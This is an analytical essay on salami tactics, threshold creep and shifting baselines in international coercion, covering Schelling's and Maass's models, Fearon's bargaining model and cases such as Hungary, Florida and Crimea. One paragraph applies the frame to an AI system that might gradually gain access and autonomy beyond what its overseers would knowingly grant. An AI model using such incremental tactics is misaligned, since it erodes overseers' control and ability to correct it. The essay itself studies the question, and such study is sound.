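# Threshold Creep and Shifting Baselines in Incremental Coercion

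## What incremental coercion is

Incremental coercion is the practice of changing a situation in one's own favour through a series of small steps, none of which the other side thinks is worth a serious fight. Most writing on it comes from the study of international politics, where the usual examples are disputed borders, islands and seas.

A small state holds an island. Its government has announced that the coast guard will seize any foreign patrol boat that comes within twelve miles of the shore, and some years ago the coast guard seized one that had strayed to eleven and a half. A neighbour that claims the same island has long kept its boats about thirty miles out. One January they patrol at twenty-five miles, and each month after that they come a mile or so closer. The following winter one of them appears at eleven and a half miles, in fog, and the neighbour's navy blames a faulty instrument.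 The island's government sends a letter. A month later the boats are at eleven miles in clear weather, and the government sends another. The coast guard finally seizes a boat when it comes to eight miles.

The neighbour is the *challenger*, the party that tries to change the existing state of affairs in its favour. The island's government is the *defender*, the party that set the limit and has to decide whether to respond. The *stated threshold* is the announced limit whose crossing should bring a response, here twelve miles. The *effective threshold* is the smallest act that brings a response in practice, and by the end of the story that is an approach to eight miles. Between twelve miles and eight, the challenger's boats can come and go and receive only letters, which do not count as a response because the government had promised a seizure.

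A *baseline* is the state of affairs against which people judge the size of a new act. A duty officer who logs a boat at eleven miles can compare that distance with last month's, a change of half a mile, or with the thirty miles of two years ago, a change of nineteen. No regulation specifies which he should use. If he always compares with the previous month, he has a *shifting baseline*, one that moves with the challenger's latest position.

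Each new patrol line is also a *fait accompli*, a change that one side makes without the other's consent and that the other must then accept or try to reverse. A starker example would be a steel platform that the neighbour's engineers bolt to a reef over a holiday weekend. *Salami tactics* are repeated, limited faits accomplis, each too small to provoke major retaliation. Richard Maass's *Salami Tactics* (2021), the fullest attempt to define the term, adds two conditions. The two sides must be in a lasting rivalry, so that each treats the other's gain as its own loss, and the challenger must have some prospect of repeating the move. Under this definition, a government is using salami tactics even if it notices the opening for a second move only after making the first, or if its first attempt fails.

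Maass also gives "too small to provoke retaliation" an exact meaning. In his model the defender accepts a fait accompli when

*r* > *v*(*i* + *x*)

where *r* is the cost of retaliating, *v* the probability that retaliation would undo the change, *i* the influence the defender has just lost, and *x* what it expects to lose to further encroachment if it lets this one go. Suppose the defender has an even chance of removing the platform, values the lost reef at 4 and fears later losses worth 2. It will put up with the platform if removal costs more than 3. If it regards the platform as an isolated incident, *x* drops to zero and any cost above 2 is enough to hold it back. This is why a challenger has reason to blame fog and instruments: an apparent accident lowers *x*. It also has reason to build in steel, because a change that nobody can undo brings *v* close to zero, and then the defender accepts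 it at almost any cost of retaliating. Maass defines all these quantities as the challenger's leaders estimate them, so the inequality explains why a challenger would try its luck. The defender may see the matter differently.

### Two processes

The story of the island involves two processes that are easy to confuse. In the first, the challenger chooses acts that fall short of a fixed limit, or of what the defender will bother to punish. In the second, the defender's idea of what is normal shifts as acts go unanswered.

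A challenger's gains can accumulate while the defender's baseline stays the same. Suppose the neighbour builds five platforms in five years, all of them thirteen miles out. The officers on the island compare each one with the empty sea on their old charts and are as angry about the fifth as they were about the first. Maass mentions a psychological reason to expect this, a bias against updating one's reference point after a loss, which would make a defender less willing to accept what has happened. Whether people keep an old baseline or gradually adopt a new one is an empirical question, so the definitions should not assume an answer.

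A baseline can shift without threshold creep. During a government crisis, the neighbour's boats sail to within four miles in a single night. The neighbour has made no attempt to stay below the threshold for a response, but the cabinet is busy and nobody responds. Three years later, the officers who remember the empty sea have retired, and their successors consider boats at four miles normal. A baseline can also shift without anyone intending it, as could happen if fishing crews followed the fish a little further in each season.

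*Threshold creep* is a rise in the effective threshold, the size of the intrusion that the defender tolerates in practice, while the stated threshold stays the same. A higher effective threshold means that boats can come closer before the defender acts, even though the line on the chart has not moved. A shifting baseline is one possible cause. Another is a loss of capacity. If the government has sold half its cutters, the officers may still think a boat at nine miles is an outrage but have nothing to send. A baseline can also shift without threshold creep. If the boats come in from thirty miles to twelve and a half and stop, the islanders may grow used to seeing them while the coast guard remains ready to seize the first one that crosses the line.

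An outsider who sees only that a boat came to eleven miles and nothing happened cannot tell these apart, or even tell whether the threshold has risen. The coast guard may never have meant to enforce the last few miles, in which case the boat only found an existing gap. In the invented case, the earlier seizure shows that the threshold did rise. Real cases often lack such a record, so many claims that a limit has "eroded" are harder to establish than they seem.

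### Whether it is coercion

Some scholars would object to calling any of this coercion, because in the strict usage, to coerce is to get one's way by threats. The economist Thomas Schelling, whose work in the 1960s still shapes the subject, divided threats into two kinds in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966). Deterrence aims to keep an opponent from starting something, and "compellence", a term he coined, aims to make the opponent do something. In a typical case of either kind, the target still holds the thing in dispute while it decides how to respond.

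*Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis*, a US Army War College interview with a researcher named Colas, starts from Schelling's distinction between brute force and coercion. An army uses brute force when it invades, and coercion when it masses on the border until the other side gives up the territory. A fait accompli fits neither category well. The challenger takes first, as an invader does, but takes an amount that it hopes nobody will fight over.

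Van Jackson, a former Pentagon strategist, argues in *Grappling with the Fait Accompli* (2016) that coercion by definition requires a threat, and that many faits accomplis deliberately avoid making one. He classifies faits accomplis as gradual or decisive, and as coercive or non-coercive. On Jackson's reading, Egyptian president Gamal Abdel Nasser's nationalisation of the Suez Canal in 1956 was decisive and non-coercive. North Korea's small, repeated attacks, which weaken the credibility of the alliance between the United States and South Korea, are gradual. Salami tactics are also gradual, and under this strict definition only some of them are coercion. The distinction matters because states' territorial gains through faits accomplis since the First World War outnumber their gains through threats by about nine to one, according to a count by the political scientist Dan Altman that Maass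 cites.

The wider usage applies "coercion" to pressure that builds up through accumulated steps, and Schelling himself used it this way. His example is a landlord who wants a tenant gone. Manhandling the family would start a fight, so he turns off the water and electricity and waits. In June 1945, when French troops had occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against Allied plans, President Truman stopped issuing supplies to the French army until it withdrew. Schelling called this "coercive pressure", and its advantage was that no single day of it gave the French a reason to shoot. Truman's message was also a threat in the strict sense, while the landlord may have said nothing to his tenant.

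The two usages are closer than they appear in the argument over them, because taking something and keeping it are separate acts. The neighbour threatens nobody while its engineers bolt the platform to the reef. On Monday morning a warship is anchored alongside, and anyone who wants the platform gone must be ready to fight. That is deterrence, which is coercion by Schelling's own definition. Maass quotes an older study by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing on this reversal of roles, in which the former defender becomes the potential challenger and must risk starting the next confrontation. Many salami campaigns therefore alternate between taking something without a threat and using threats to keep it.

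The phrase "incremental coercion" makes sense only in the wider usage of "coercion". It covers small steps that together leave the defender worse off than it would ever have agreed to be, whether or not each step came with a threat. This usage includes faits accomplis, but findings about whether threats work do not apply to them without further argument.

### From Hungary to Schelling

The term "salami tactics" comes from Hungary. In the election of November 1945, the Smallholders' Party, a moderate right-wing party, won 57 per cent of the vote and the Communists won 17. By the middle of 1948, the Communists had absorbed or broken every rival party. Their leader, Mátyás Rákosi, explained how in *How we took over Hungary*, an address to a party training course on 29 February 1952 (Rákosi, 1952). By his account, more than 40,000 demonstrators gathered in Budapest in March 1946 to support a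 list of left-wing demands, and the Smallholders gave way and expelled 21 of their own deputies. More expulsions followed, and Rákosi said the Communists called this work "Salami Tactics".

Elsewhere in the address, Rákosi described how the Communists also opened with modest demands, so that their opponents had no cause to unite, and raised them later. They asked for government control of the banks before nationalisation of the largest ones, and for the mines before the machine factories. They nationalised all of industry in four or five phases over several years. The English text of the address applies the salami label only to the expulsions. In April of that year, press reports also applied it to the rising demands, and in TIME's *Hungary Salami Tactics* Rákosi defines the method as "demanding a little more each day", which is closer to what people mean by it now.

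Rákosi may not have invented the image. The Oxford English Dictionary's citations, reproduced in Popik's *Salami Tactics*, include a magazine report of 9 June 1947, just after the Smallholder prime minister fell, that people in Budapest were saying Rákosi had eaten the last of the salami. His claim to have followed a method is also doubtful. The historian Peter Kenez thinks Rákosi gave himself too much credit. In *Before the Uprising*, Kenez (2022) writes that the Communists had no carefully drawn-up plan for gradually eliminating the opposition; they grew bolder as the Cold War set in and Moscow allowed, encouraged or ordered them to. The Red Army occupied the country throughout. In February 1947, when parliament refused to lift the immunity of the Smallholder leader Béla Kovács, the Soviet authorities arrested him. Rákosi also openly acknowledged that his party had fully controlled the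 state security police from the day it was created, rather than taking it over gradually.

The original salami tactics were thus coercion in the strict sense. The Communists made demands backed by a crowd, a police force and a foreign army, and the Smallholders gave up parts of their own party in the hope of saving the rest. Schelling changed the term's character when he took it up in 1966. He joked that a child must have invented salami tactics, and described one whose parents have told him not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in. Then he stands up, and nobody objects because no more of him is wet than before. He begins to wade, and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. The child acts without making demands or threats, and leaves his parents to decide whether each small advance is worth a confrontation. Schelling used the story to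 show how a challenger gets around an adversary's commitments. Maass built his definition on the same idea, and the term now refers mainly to faits accomplis rather than demands.

### The gray zone

Much of the recent writing on such conduct calls it the *gray zone*, a term that became fashionable in American defence circles around 2015. Hal Brands, in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Paradoxes of the Gray Zone* (2016), uses it for coercive activity that a state deliberately keeps below the threshold of open war. The analyst Michael Mazarr defines it more narrowly, as activity in which the challenger avoids triggering retaliation, relies on non-military or quasi-military tools, moves gradually, and combines several lines of effort.

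The label was criticised at once. The best-known criticism came from Adam Elkus, who argued in *50 Shades of Gray* (2015) that the concept lacks strategic sense. IMOA's *The Danger of the Gray Zone* summarises his complaint that the term covers Russia's efforts to destabilise Ukraine, China's in the South China Sea, and the wars of armed groups in Syria, Iraq and Nigeria, without separating these supposedly new tactics from older wars for limited ends. RAND's commentary *Struggle in the Gray Zone and World Order* (2015) took up the criticism within a week. Elkus also criticised Mazarr's four marks in War on the Rocks' *Abandon All Hope, Ye Who Enter Here*. He granted that they at least set some bounds, but thought they described only a more elaborate form of old strategies of erosion.

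*Blurred Lines* (Stoker and Whiteside, 2020) is harsher, arguing that "gray zone" and its European counterpart, "hybrid war", do more harm than good because they distort the concepts of war and peace. Even so, Milevski (2024), in *When Does Gray Zone Confrontation End?*, still counts "gray zone" among the most fashionable strategic concepts in the United States. Jackson plausibly explains its appeal: scholars had paid so little direct attention to the fait accompli that policymakers had no category for what worried them.

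Critics of the term "gray zone" have the stronger argument when the subject is small steps. The term places an act on a scale between peace and war, but it does not show whether the acts add up or whether the defender has begun to measure them from a new starting point. A state that directs hostile broadcasts at its neighbour for ten years is in the gray zone throughout, yet it may never gain any territory.

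The same questions arise where the challenger might be an AI system. The defenders are then the people who decide its *access* (the systems, data, accounts and money it can use) and its *autonomy* (how much it does without a person approving or checking it). Could such a system gain far more of both than anyone would have granted at once, through expansions that each looked unremarkable at the time?

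## Why a fixed threshold draws action just below it

The island's government has promised to seize any boat that comes within twelve miles. If it ignores a boat at eleven miles, it breaks its word in front of its own voters and the region's navies. It can ignore a boat at thirteen miles without breaking any promise, though the islanders may dislike both boats about equally. A captain who gains a little from every mile he comes closer will therefore sail to just over twelve miles and stay there.

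Schelling explained in *The Art of Commitment* why governments publicly promise to fight. A defender that would rather not fight can persuade others that it will by first ensuring that backing down would do it overwhelming harm. A public promise is one way to do this. But the harm follows only if the defender breaks its promise, so a promise to defend twelve miles adds nothing to the defence of the thirteenth.

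All this assumes that the challenger's gains come in degrees, as they do with fishing grounds and patrol areas. A neighbour that wanted only the harbour would have no use for the water at thirteen miles, so the limit would give it no reason to send boats there.

### A threat too large for the offence

The challenger may also be able to cross the line slightly without triggering the threatened response. Suppose the island had threatened war instead of seizure. If a boat came in to eleven and a half miles, nobody would expect the cabinet to start a war over half a mile of water. Schelling imagined the United States threatening general war over every minor breach of a code of etiquette it had written for the Soviet bloc. Washington could lay down any rules it liked if Moscow believed the threat, but Moscow would not, because it would expect the Americans to reconsider and find a way to offer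 what Schelling's children called "one more chance".

He gave a smaller example in a footnote. Tanks are poor at controlling a riot because they threaten so much harm that the crowd doubts the crews will fire their machine guns, even to protect one another. A bumper with a mild electric charge protects a tank better, since it works automatically and does little harm.

Schelling allowed that a trip-wire can threaten damage far greater than the value of what it protects, because the charge never goes off if the threat works. Disproportion becomes a problem when the response is not automatic, because a cabinet that meets after the boat has crossed will weigh the damage of a war against the value of the water. A defender cannot automate every response, however. Slantchev (2014) points out in the lecture notes *National Security Strategy* that a warning system sensitive enough to catch a scattered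 attack will sometimes react to a stray satellite. A sensible government would therefore automate responses only to large, unmistakable acts and leave the small ones to the cabinet.

A defender whose threat to resist an invasion is fully credible can therefore still lose a reef. Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, illustrates this with an armed robber and a rich man holding his wallet. The robber can shoot the man and take the wallet, demand it at gunpoint, or snatch it and bet that the owner won't attack an armed man to get it back. Only the demand depends on a credible threat to shoot, though the gun also helps the robber keep the wallet afterwards. Altman concludes that a threat credible enough to deter an all-out attack may fail to deter a limited grab.

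By the time the owner can react, the roles have reversed as Snyder and Diesing described, and he would have to start any fight. Schelling described this position using the legal idea of the "last clear chance", under which the blame for a collision may fall on whoever could last have avoided it. If both sides dread the collision, the advantage often goes to the one who first arranges matters in his own favour and leaves the other side the last chance to avoid it.

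### Probes that a challenger can disown

Schelling's wading child has an excuse at each stage, such as that he is walking back and forth, so it all averages out. Governments also benefit from the fact that nobody can be sure what they intended. Schelling wrote that no country will start a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander over the border. An East German official who blocks the road to Berlin may really not have received his orders.

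The possibility of an honest mistake makes a deliberate trespass less risky. If the defender resists, the challenger says that the boat had lost its way or the captain exceeded his orders, and withdraws without having backed down. If nobody resists, the boat stays and others follow, and the challenger can soon claim a customary right to be there. Schelling described this as pushing the commitment back, or "raising the threshold". The challenger risks having to apologize but may gain a mile of sea. Maass notes in *Salami Tactics* that even a failed attempt shows the challenger how much the other side cares.

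However, excuses become less believable with repetition. A broken compass is plausible once, but not six times in a year. Maass warns that frequent or brazen moves make a challenger appear to have unlimited aims. Schelling commented on two cases that "salami tactics do not always work." He thought the Soviet Union had made this kind of mistake in Cuba, where it kept taking small steps, perhaps hoping that American tolerance would grow with each one. He suspected that the Korean War also began as an incident that its planners hoped would fall below the American threshold for a response.

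### Where limits leave gaps

*Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, a doctoral thesis by Altman (2015), describes crises in which the challenger looks for something it can take on its own, the defender draws red lines to stop it, and the challenger then searches those lines for weaknesses. In Altman's phrase, the challenger tries to "advance without attacking", taking as much as possible without crossing the line or openly firing on the other side. This differs from the usual account, in which two governments try to convince each other that they are willing to fight.

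Some gaps are geographic. Altman argues that a challenger can gain ground with less risk of war where a border is ambiguous or an island lies awkwardly between two countries' core territories. Most of the land grabs he counted were in such places. A defender of an uncertain border must first show that someone crossed it. The share of grabs in these places does not by itself prove that ambiguity attracts them, since governments also quarrel most over land whose ownership is unclear.

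Other gaps are in the wording of the threat. Slantchev invents a Soviet campaign against West Berlin in which the West has threatened to resist an invasion. Moscow sends military advisers to East Germany, then some tank brigades to help with the training. After a few staged incidents along the city's perimeter, it moves in a division to keep order, and later it closes the corridor that supplies the city. At every stage Slantchev asks, "Is this an invasion?", and each time the move can be described as something else. By the end the Soviets hold Berlin. The story is a caricature, but the West faced a similar question when East Germany built the Berlin Wall. According to Athenarium's notes on Schelling's book, Schelling asked whether the Western commitment to Berlin required forceful opposition to a wall, and thought the Soviets had probably expected a lenient reading of that commitment.

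Choosing a different forbidden act may only move the gap. Altman and Miller studied the lines that governments draw against the spread of nuclear weapons, which may forbid enriching uranium, building a weapon or testing one. A would-be nuclear state can exploit weaknesses in each. If only testing is forbidden, a state can build a bomb and leave it untested. A ban on enrichment would catch the programme much earlier, but the defender would then have to punish a country that has no bomb, so the threat would again be too large for the offence.

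Even when a limit clearly defines what is forbidden, there can still be doubt about who crossed it. Schelling mentions the "volunteers" whom communist governments sent into foreign trouble spots. In February 2014, soldiers without markings set up checkpoints between Crimea and the rest of Ukraine, and President Putin suggested that they were local self-defence groups who might have bought their uniforms in shops. He later admitted that Russian servicemen had backed the self-defence groups. *Gray Zone Attacks Against U.S. Allies and Partners* (Diaz, 2026) describes recent attacks of the same type, including cut undersea cables, arson, and assassination plots that states carry out through criminals. The attacking state needs its denial to hold only for a while, because a government that isn't sure whom to punish will usually wait while the damage is done.

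The last gap, the one in Altman's phrase, is everything a state can do without shooting, since many commitments are in practice only promises to shoot back. In his two main case studies, the Berlin blockade of 1948–49 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, defenders used this gap too. Soviet forces closed the land routes to West Berlin without firing. The Western powers then flew in supplies, and the Soviets could have stopped the flights only by attacking the aircraft. In Slantchev's simplified model of the Cuban crisis, an American air strike would have forced Moscow to choose between fighting and humiliation. A naval blockade instead left the next dangerous step to the Soviet ships, and Moscow preferred not to take it because it expected the Americans to fight if it did.

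### Maass's two-stage model

Maass modeled the two decisions formally. The challenger first decides whether to carry out a fait accompli. If it does, the defender decides whether to accept the result or retaliate. As in the reef platform example, the defender accepts when *r* > *v*(*i* + *x*), meaning that it would lose more by retaliating than it could expect to save in present and future influence.

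The challenger's half needs four more quantities. The act costs it *c*. It hopes for further gains worth *g* after the first. (Maass uses *x* for both sides' expectations and tells them apart with subscripts.) If the defender retaliates, the challenger suffers a punishment *u*. And it thinks there is a probability *p* that the defender will simply accept. The challenger should then act when

(1 − *v*(1 − *p*))(*i* + *g*) > *c* + (1 − *p*)*u*

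The defender retaliates with probability 1 − *p*, and retaliation succeeds with probability *v*, so the challenger loses what it took with probability *v*(1 − *p*). The left side is therefore the present and future gain multiplied by the chance of keeping it. The right side is the cost of the act plus the expected punishment. If the challenger is sure that the defender will accept the act, *p* is 1 and the condition reduces to *i* + *g* > *c*.

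Maass treats the size of the gain, *i*, as given. If the challenger can choose it, the two inequalities together set a floor and a ceiling:

*c* − *g* < *i* < *r*/*v* − *x*

In the platform example, the island's navy has an even chance of removing the platform, the islanders fear later losses worth 2, and removal would cost them 3.5. The ceiling is 3.5/0.5 − 2, or 5. The islanders would tolerate a platform on a reef worth 4 or 4.9, but would send the navy if the reef were worth 5.1. The neighbour should therefore choose the reef worth 4.9 over the one worth 4, unless it costs more to build on. If building costs the neighbour 1 and it hopes for later gains worth 3, the floor is below zero, so it would build even on a reef that was worthless in itself. This may be why the first step in such a series can look too trivial to be hostile.

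In the model, that ceiling is the effective threshold, and it exists whether or not anyone has announced a limit. Maass's equations don't include an announced limit, but one is easy to add. Suppose the government loses 1 in reputation whenever it lets an act pass that it had promised to punish. That loss offsets part of what it would lose by retaliating, so the ceiling for forbidden acts drops to (3.5 − 1)/0.5 − 2 = 3, while the ceiling for acts the promise doesn't mention stays at 5. The government would therefore send the navy against a platform worth 4 at eleven miles, where the promise applies, but would only send a letter if the same platform were at thirteen miles, where it doesn't.

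Maass combines his inequalities into one, *r* > *v*(*c* + *x* − *g*), and derives from it five conditions that favour salami tactics: the defender would lose a lot by retaliating, reversal is unlikely, the challenger loses little by acting, the defender has little fear of further moves, and the challenger expects to make them. The combined inequality no longer includes the size of the gain, so it can be used to test whether a slice of some size could succeed, but not whether a particular slice will.

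The last two conditions have to be considered together because only the difference between *x* and *g* appears in the combined inequality. If both sides expect the same future, the two terms cancel. Earlier models, including one by the political scientist James Fearon, had both sides discount the future equally. In Maass's model, a challenger does best when it privately expects a long series of moves and has persuaded the defender that there will be no second one. To persuade the defender, it can claim a legal right, blame somebody else, or announce that this is its last demand. Such claims also help people in the defender's government who would rather do nothing.

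Maass describes a second scenario, in which the challenger expects punishment and goes ahead anyway. The defender's inequality is reversed, *r* < *v*(*i* + *x*), and with *p* at zero the challenger acts if (1 − *v*)(*i* + *g*) > *c* + *u*. If the cost of removing the platform falls from 3.5 to 2, the islanders will certainly try to remove it. With a punishment worth 2, the neighbour still builds, because an even chance of keeping 7 is worth 3.5 and the certain cost is 3. A punishment worth 3 would raise that cost to 4 and stop it.

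Maass uses the example of Crimea. He argues that by 2014 Putin had good reason to expect sanctions, but wanted to secure the naval base at Sevastopol and keep Ukraine out of NATO, and judged that nobody would reverse the annexation. Russia's prime minister later put the cost of the sanctions at more than $100 billion by the end of 2015. Putin had probably expected a lower cost, because oil was still around $100 a barrel in August 2014, months after the annexation, and its price fell only later.

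The example shows a weakness in the model, where retaliation can benefit the defender only by undoing the loss. If the chance of that is close to zero, as Maass thinks it was in Crimea, the defender should accept the loss and avoid the cost of sanctions. The United States and the European Union imposed sanctions anyway, presumably for another reason, such as to discourage the next attempt. The model has no term for the benefit of deterring a future attempt even if the punishment doesn't reverse this one.

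### Florida, 1810 to 1819

Maass's longer historical case is the American annexation of Florida, then a Spanish possession that stretched west along the Gulf coast. In 1810 President James Madison sent an agent named William Wykoff to tell people in West Florida that the United States would welcome them if they separated from Spain. Rebels seized the Spanish fort at Baton Rouge that September, and a month later Madison announced that he was annexing the surrounding district. Up to that point, the United States had committed only one man and told the governor of Mississippi to have some militia ready.

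The next attempt was clumsier. Another agent, George Mathews, gathered 70 Georgians and nine Floridians who called themselves "Patriots", and in March 1812 they took Amelia Island on the Atlantic coast. Britain protested and Madison disavowed Mathews, but told the governor of Georgia not to make the Patriots return anything to Spain. By then the United States was close to war with Britain. During that war the Senate narrowly rejected a plan to seize all of Florida, but Congress authorised the capture of Mobile, which surrendered without a fight in April 1813.

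The largest step came in the spring of 1818, when General Andrew Jackson marched into Florida with more than a thousand men. His orders were to deal with the Seminoles, but he took every remaining Spanish fort except St Augustine. He ordered the capture of St Augustine too, but President James Monroe stopped him. Monroe rebuked Jackson firmly enough to convince Luis de Onís, the Spanish negotiator, that Jackson had acted on his own. Secretary of State John Quincy Adams, the American negotiator, then used the seizures as leverage, warning Onís that without an early agreement Spain would no longer have Florida to give. Spain ceded Florida in 1819. In return, the United States took on up to $5 million of private claims against Spain and accepted a fixed border with Spanish Mexico.

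All five of Maass's conditions appear in this case, but they do not seem to have mattered equally. Retaliation was extremely dangerous for Spain, because rebels in South America had brought its empire close to collapse and a war with the United States could have finished it. In October 1818 the European powers agreed to refuse Spain military aid, and that December Adams threatened to recognise the new Latin American republics. Spain also had almost no chance of reversing the American gains, since it had one fort left in Florida and no troops to spare. The Americans, meanwhile, expected to gain more territory. Wykoff and Mathews both had instructions to begin in the west and continue into East Florida, and within six years of renouncing Texas, Adams was asking Mexico to move the border.

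The case is weakest on the fourth condition, the defender's lack of fear. Three successive presidents had openly wanted Florida. They claimed self-defence against pirates, Native Americans and escaped slaves, and blamed private adventurers, but Spanish leaders called this "Machiavellian". The model multiplies the defender's fear by *v*, the chance of reversal, and Spain's chance was tiny, which may explain why its fear hardly mattered. The fixed border may have helped more, because it addressed Spanish fears about Mexico, where Spain still had territory to protect.

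Florida is therefore better evidence for the model's arithmetic than for the idea that small steps stay below a limit. Jackson's campaign was an invasion, but Spain's effective threshold had risen so high that its leaders chose, with some bitterness, not to treat it as a cause for war. Maass also reports no line that Spain had announced and the Americans took care not to cross. He says he chose the case because it fits the model closely, so it illustrates the five conditions but does not test them. He adds that later work could examine states that had the opportunity and did not use it.

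### Clear limits and vague ones

If a precise line shows a challenger how far it can safely go, a defender might try being vague, as the United States deliberately was about Quemoy. Quemoy is an island close to the Chinese mainland that Chiang Kai-shek's forces held from Formosa, now usually called Taiwan. President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, announced that an attack on Quemoy might or might not bring an American response, depending on whether it looked like the first stage of an attack on Formosa. This gave Beijing no level of shelling it could be sure was safe, but it also meant that after each bombardment Washington had to decide whether an attack on Formosa had begun. A government that does not want a war can nearly always decide that it has not. From 1958 on, according to Schelling's *The Art of Commitment*, the Chinese Communists kept up the pressure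 on the island, raised it when it suited them, and seemed to enjoy being able to stir up a crisis and keep it under control.

Schelling generally thought that an uncertain commitment often invites a small challenge, but that uncertainty can also help the defender. A country's reputation for occasionally reacting where it need not makes every loophole less attractive. He suggested that if a country cannot set reliable trip-wires everywhere, "an occasional booby trap placed at random" may partly serve the same purpose.

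Maass's inequality gives a rough estimate of how severe the punishment must be. If the neighbour's figures stay the same and the island retaliates against one platform in ten, chosen unpredictably, the neighbour has a 95 per cent chance of keeping a gain worth 7, at a building cost of 1. To deter it, the harm from retaliation would have to exceed 56, or fourteen times the value of the reef. Rare retaliation therefore deters only if it is very severe, and the neighbour has the usual reason to doubt such a severe threat. This calculation assumes a challenger that acts on expected value alone, and a more cautious one would stop sooner.

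A limit can be vague about which act is forbidden or about what the penalty will be. The limit at Quemoy was vague about the act. In 1954 Dulles had proposed being vague about the penalty, so that the enemy would know that aggression might bring retaliation but not when, where or how. If a defender specifies the forbidden act but not the penalty, its officials have less to argue about after a crossing and the challenger cannot easily estimate the penalty, but the challenger still knows which acts are safe.

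Clear public lines have drawbacks. Altman and Powers, in *When Redlines Fail*, warn that if an adversary ignores one, the defender must carry out its threat or look weak. The threat may also provoke the resistance it was meant to prevent. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, they advised Washington to make clear that sanctions would be heaviest if Russia invaded and lightest if it did not, because a challenger that expects punishment either way has no reason to stay on its side of the line. Altman says a clear declared policy is "no panacea" for limited grabs.

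Vague limits are also dangerous because the two sides may discover where the line is by crossing it. Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2025) treat the opening moves of an international crisis as signals about where each side's red lines are. They report some indication that crises are most prone to escalation in their early stages, as one would expect if governments are still learning what the other side will not accept. The evidence is tentative, and opening moves can escalate for many other reasons.

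Schelling preferred lines that both sides can recognise without being told. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reproduces his reasoning from *Arms and Influence*. A rule of no nuclear weapons is simple, but a rule that allows some has no natural stopping point: "Ten nuclears? Why not eleven or twenty or a hundred?" Anyone who allows one on a bridge will find the second target nearly as compelling as the first. National boundaries and rivers are also easy to recognise, and the Yalu, the river between Manchuria and North Korea, was doubly distinctive because it was both.

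Such a line helps the defender in two ways. Everyone can see when somebody has crossed it, so the cabinet doesn't need a long debate over definitions. A crossing also suggests that more will follow, because there is no obvious place to stop beyond the line. In Maass's terms, this raises *x*, the defender's fear of later losses, and so reduces the most the defender will accept. The island's shore is such a line, but a ring at twelve miles becomes one only if other governments use the same number.

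The nuclear line is Schelling's best evidence. In his 2008 preface to *Arms and Influence* (1966), he counted five or six wars since Hiroshima and Nagasaki in which one side had nuclear weapons and did not use them, including the American war in Vietnam, the British war with Argentina over the Falklands, and the Soviet war in Afghanistan, which the Soviet Union lost. Declarations alone cannot explain this restraint, because the official American position under Eisenhower was that nuclear weapons had become "conventional". President Johnson said the opposite in 1964, but by then nineteen years of non-use had already established the line. Fear of nuclear retaliation cannot be the whole explanation either, since Argentina had no nuclear weapons. Commanders may simply have found few targets worth a nuclear weapon, and the list of wars does not rule that out.

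Even so, a line that holds does not prevent harm on the permitted side of it. The wars on Schelling's list all stayed short of the nuclear line, but millions of people still died in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan.

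## When small gains add up and when they stop

Some gains make the next one easier to get. A country that takes a neighbour's airstrip can launch its next move from there, while taking a fishing ground gives it more fish. The same distinction applies to any concession, including access that people grant to an AI system.

Maass's model cannot be used to answer this, because it takes the later losses a defender fears as an input. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) instead derives those losses from what the challenger already holds. In its model, the defender foresees all of them and usually gives way anyway.

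### The model

Two states divide a territory of size 1. State 1, the challenger, holds a share *x* (a different *x* from Maass's), and state 2, the defender, holds the rest. In each period, state 1 sets a new division, which Fearon suggests picturing as a military grab. State 2 then accepts the division or goes to war. A war eliminates one state, and the winner keeps the whole territory for good.

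State 1 wins a war with probability *p*(*x*), where *x* is the share of land it held before its latest grab. The new land doesn't count yet because state 1 has not had time to turn it into military strength. If state 2 accepts the grab, state 1 enters the next period stronger.

A war costs state 2 an amount *c*₂, in units where holding the whole territory for one period is worth 1. Both states give the next period a weight of δ compared with this one. If δ is 0.9, a gain next period counts for nine-tenths of the same gain now, and holding the whole territory forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. In general, the sum is 1/(1 − δ). Both states know all these quantities.

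### The size of a slice

In the simplest case *p*(*x*) = *x*, so a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory. Suppose each state holds half, *c*₂ is 1 and δ is 0.9. If state 2 fights now, it has an even chance of a prize worth 10 and loses 1 in the fighting, so the war is worth 4 to it.

State 2 could also give up a slice of size *s* and put off the war until the next period. Waiting saves 0.1, because a loss of 1 from war next period counts as only 0.9 today. But state 2 loses *s* by going without the slice in the meantime. Its chance of winning next period also falls by *s*, and the prize is then worth 9 in today's terms, so it loses another 9*s*. State 2 breaks even when 10*s* = 0.1, or *s* = 0.01.

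State 1 takes exactly that much. If it took more, state 2 would fight, and war is costly for state 1 too. If it took less, it would give up land that it could have had for nothing. State 2 cannot hope to do better by waiting, because next period state 1 will again take just enough to leave it indifferent. In symbols, state 2 accepts a new share *x*ₜ as long as

(1 − *p*(*x*ₜ₋₁))/(1 − δ) − *c*₂ ≤ (1 − *x*ₜ) + δ[(1 − *p*(*x*ₜ))/(1 − δ) − *c*₂]

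The left side is the value of fighting now. The right side is the value of holding what remains for one period and then being in a position worth the same as fighting next period. If the two sides are equal and *p*(*x*) = *x*, state 1 takes a slice of *c*₂(1 − δ)² each period. With the numbers above, the slice is 1 × 0.1² = 0.01, so state 1 goes from half the territory to all of it in 50 periods.

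If war costs state 2 twice as much, the slice grows to 0.02 and the process takes 25 periods instead of 50. If δ is 0.99 instead, the slice shrinks to 0.0001 and the process takes 5,000 periods. A more patient defender therefore still loses all its land, but more slowly.

Fearon compares this with a dispute over something that brings no military strength. State 1 would then take *c*₂(1 − δ), or 0.1, in the first period and never get any more. When land does bring strength, state 2 concedes much more slowly, so state 1 needs ten periods to gain the same 0.1, but it keeps gaining after that.

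### Gains that compound and gains that level off

The result changes if an extra piece of land adds more or less to a state's chance of winning. Fearon uses the line

*p*(*x*) = ½(1 − *b*) + *bx*

and cuts it off at 0 and 1, since it is a probability. The slope *b* measures how much the chance of winning rises with extra territory, and the case above has a slope of 1. Scholars of international relations call a low slope "defence dominance", because a small state can still hold out against a larger one, and a high slope "offence dominance".

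The break-even calculation for state 2 now gives a slice of

[*c*₂(1 − δ) + *p*(*x*) − *x*] / [1 + *b*δ/(1 − δ)]

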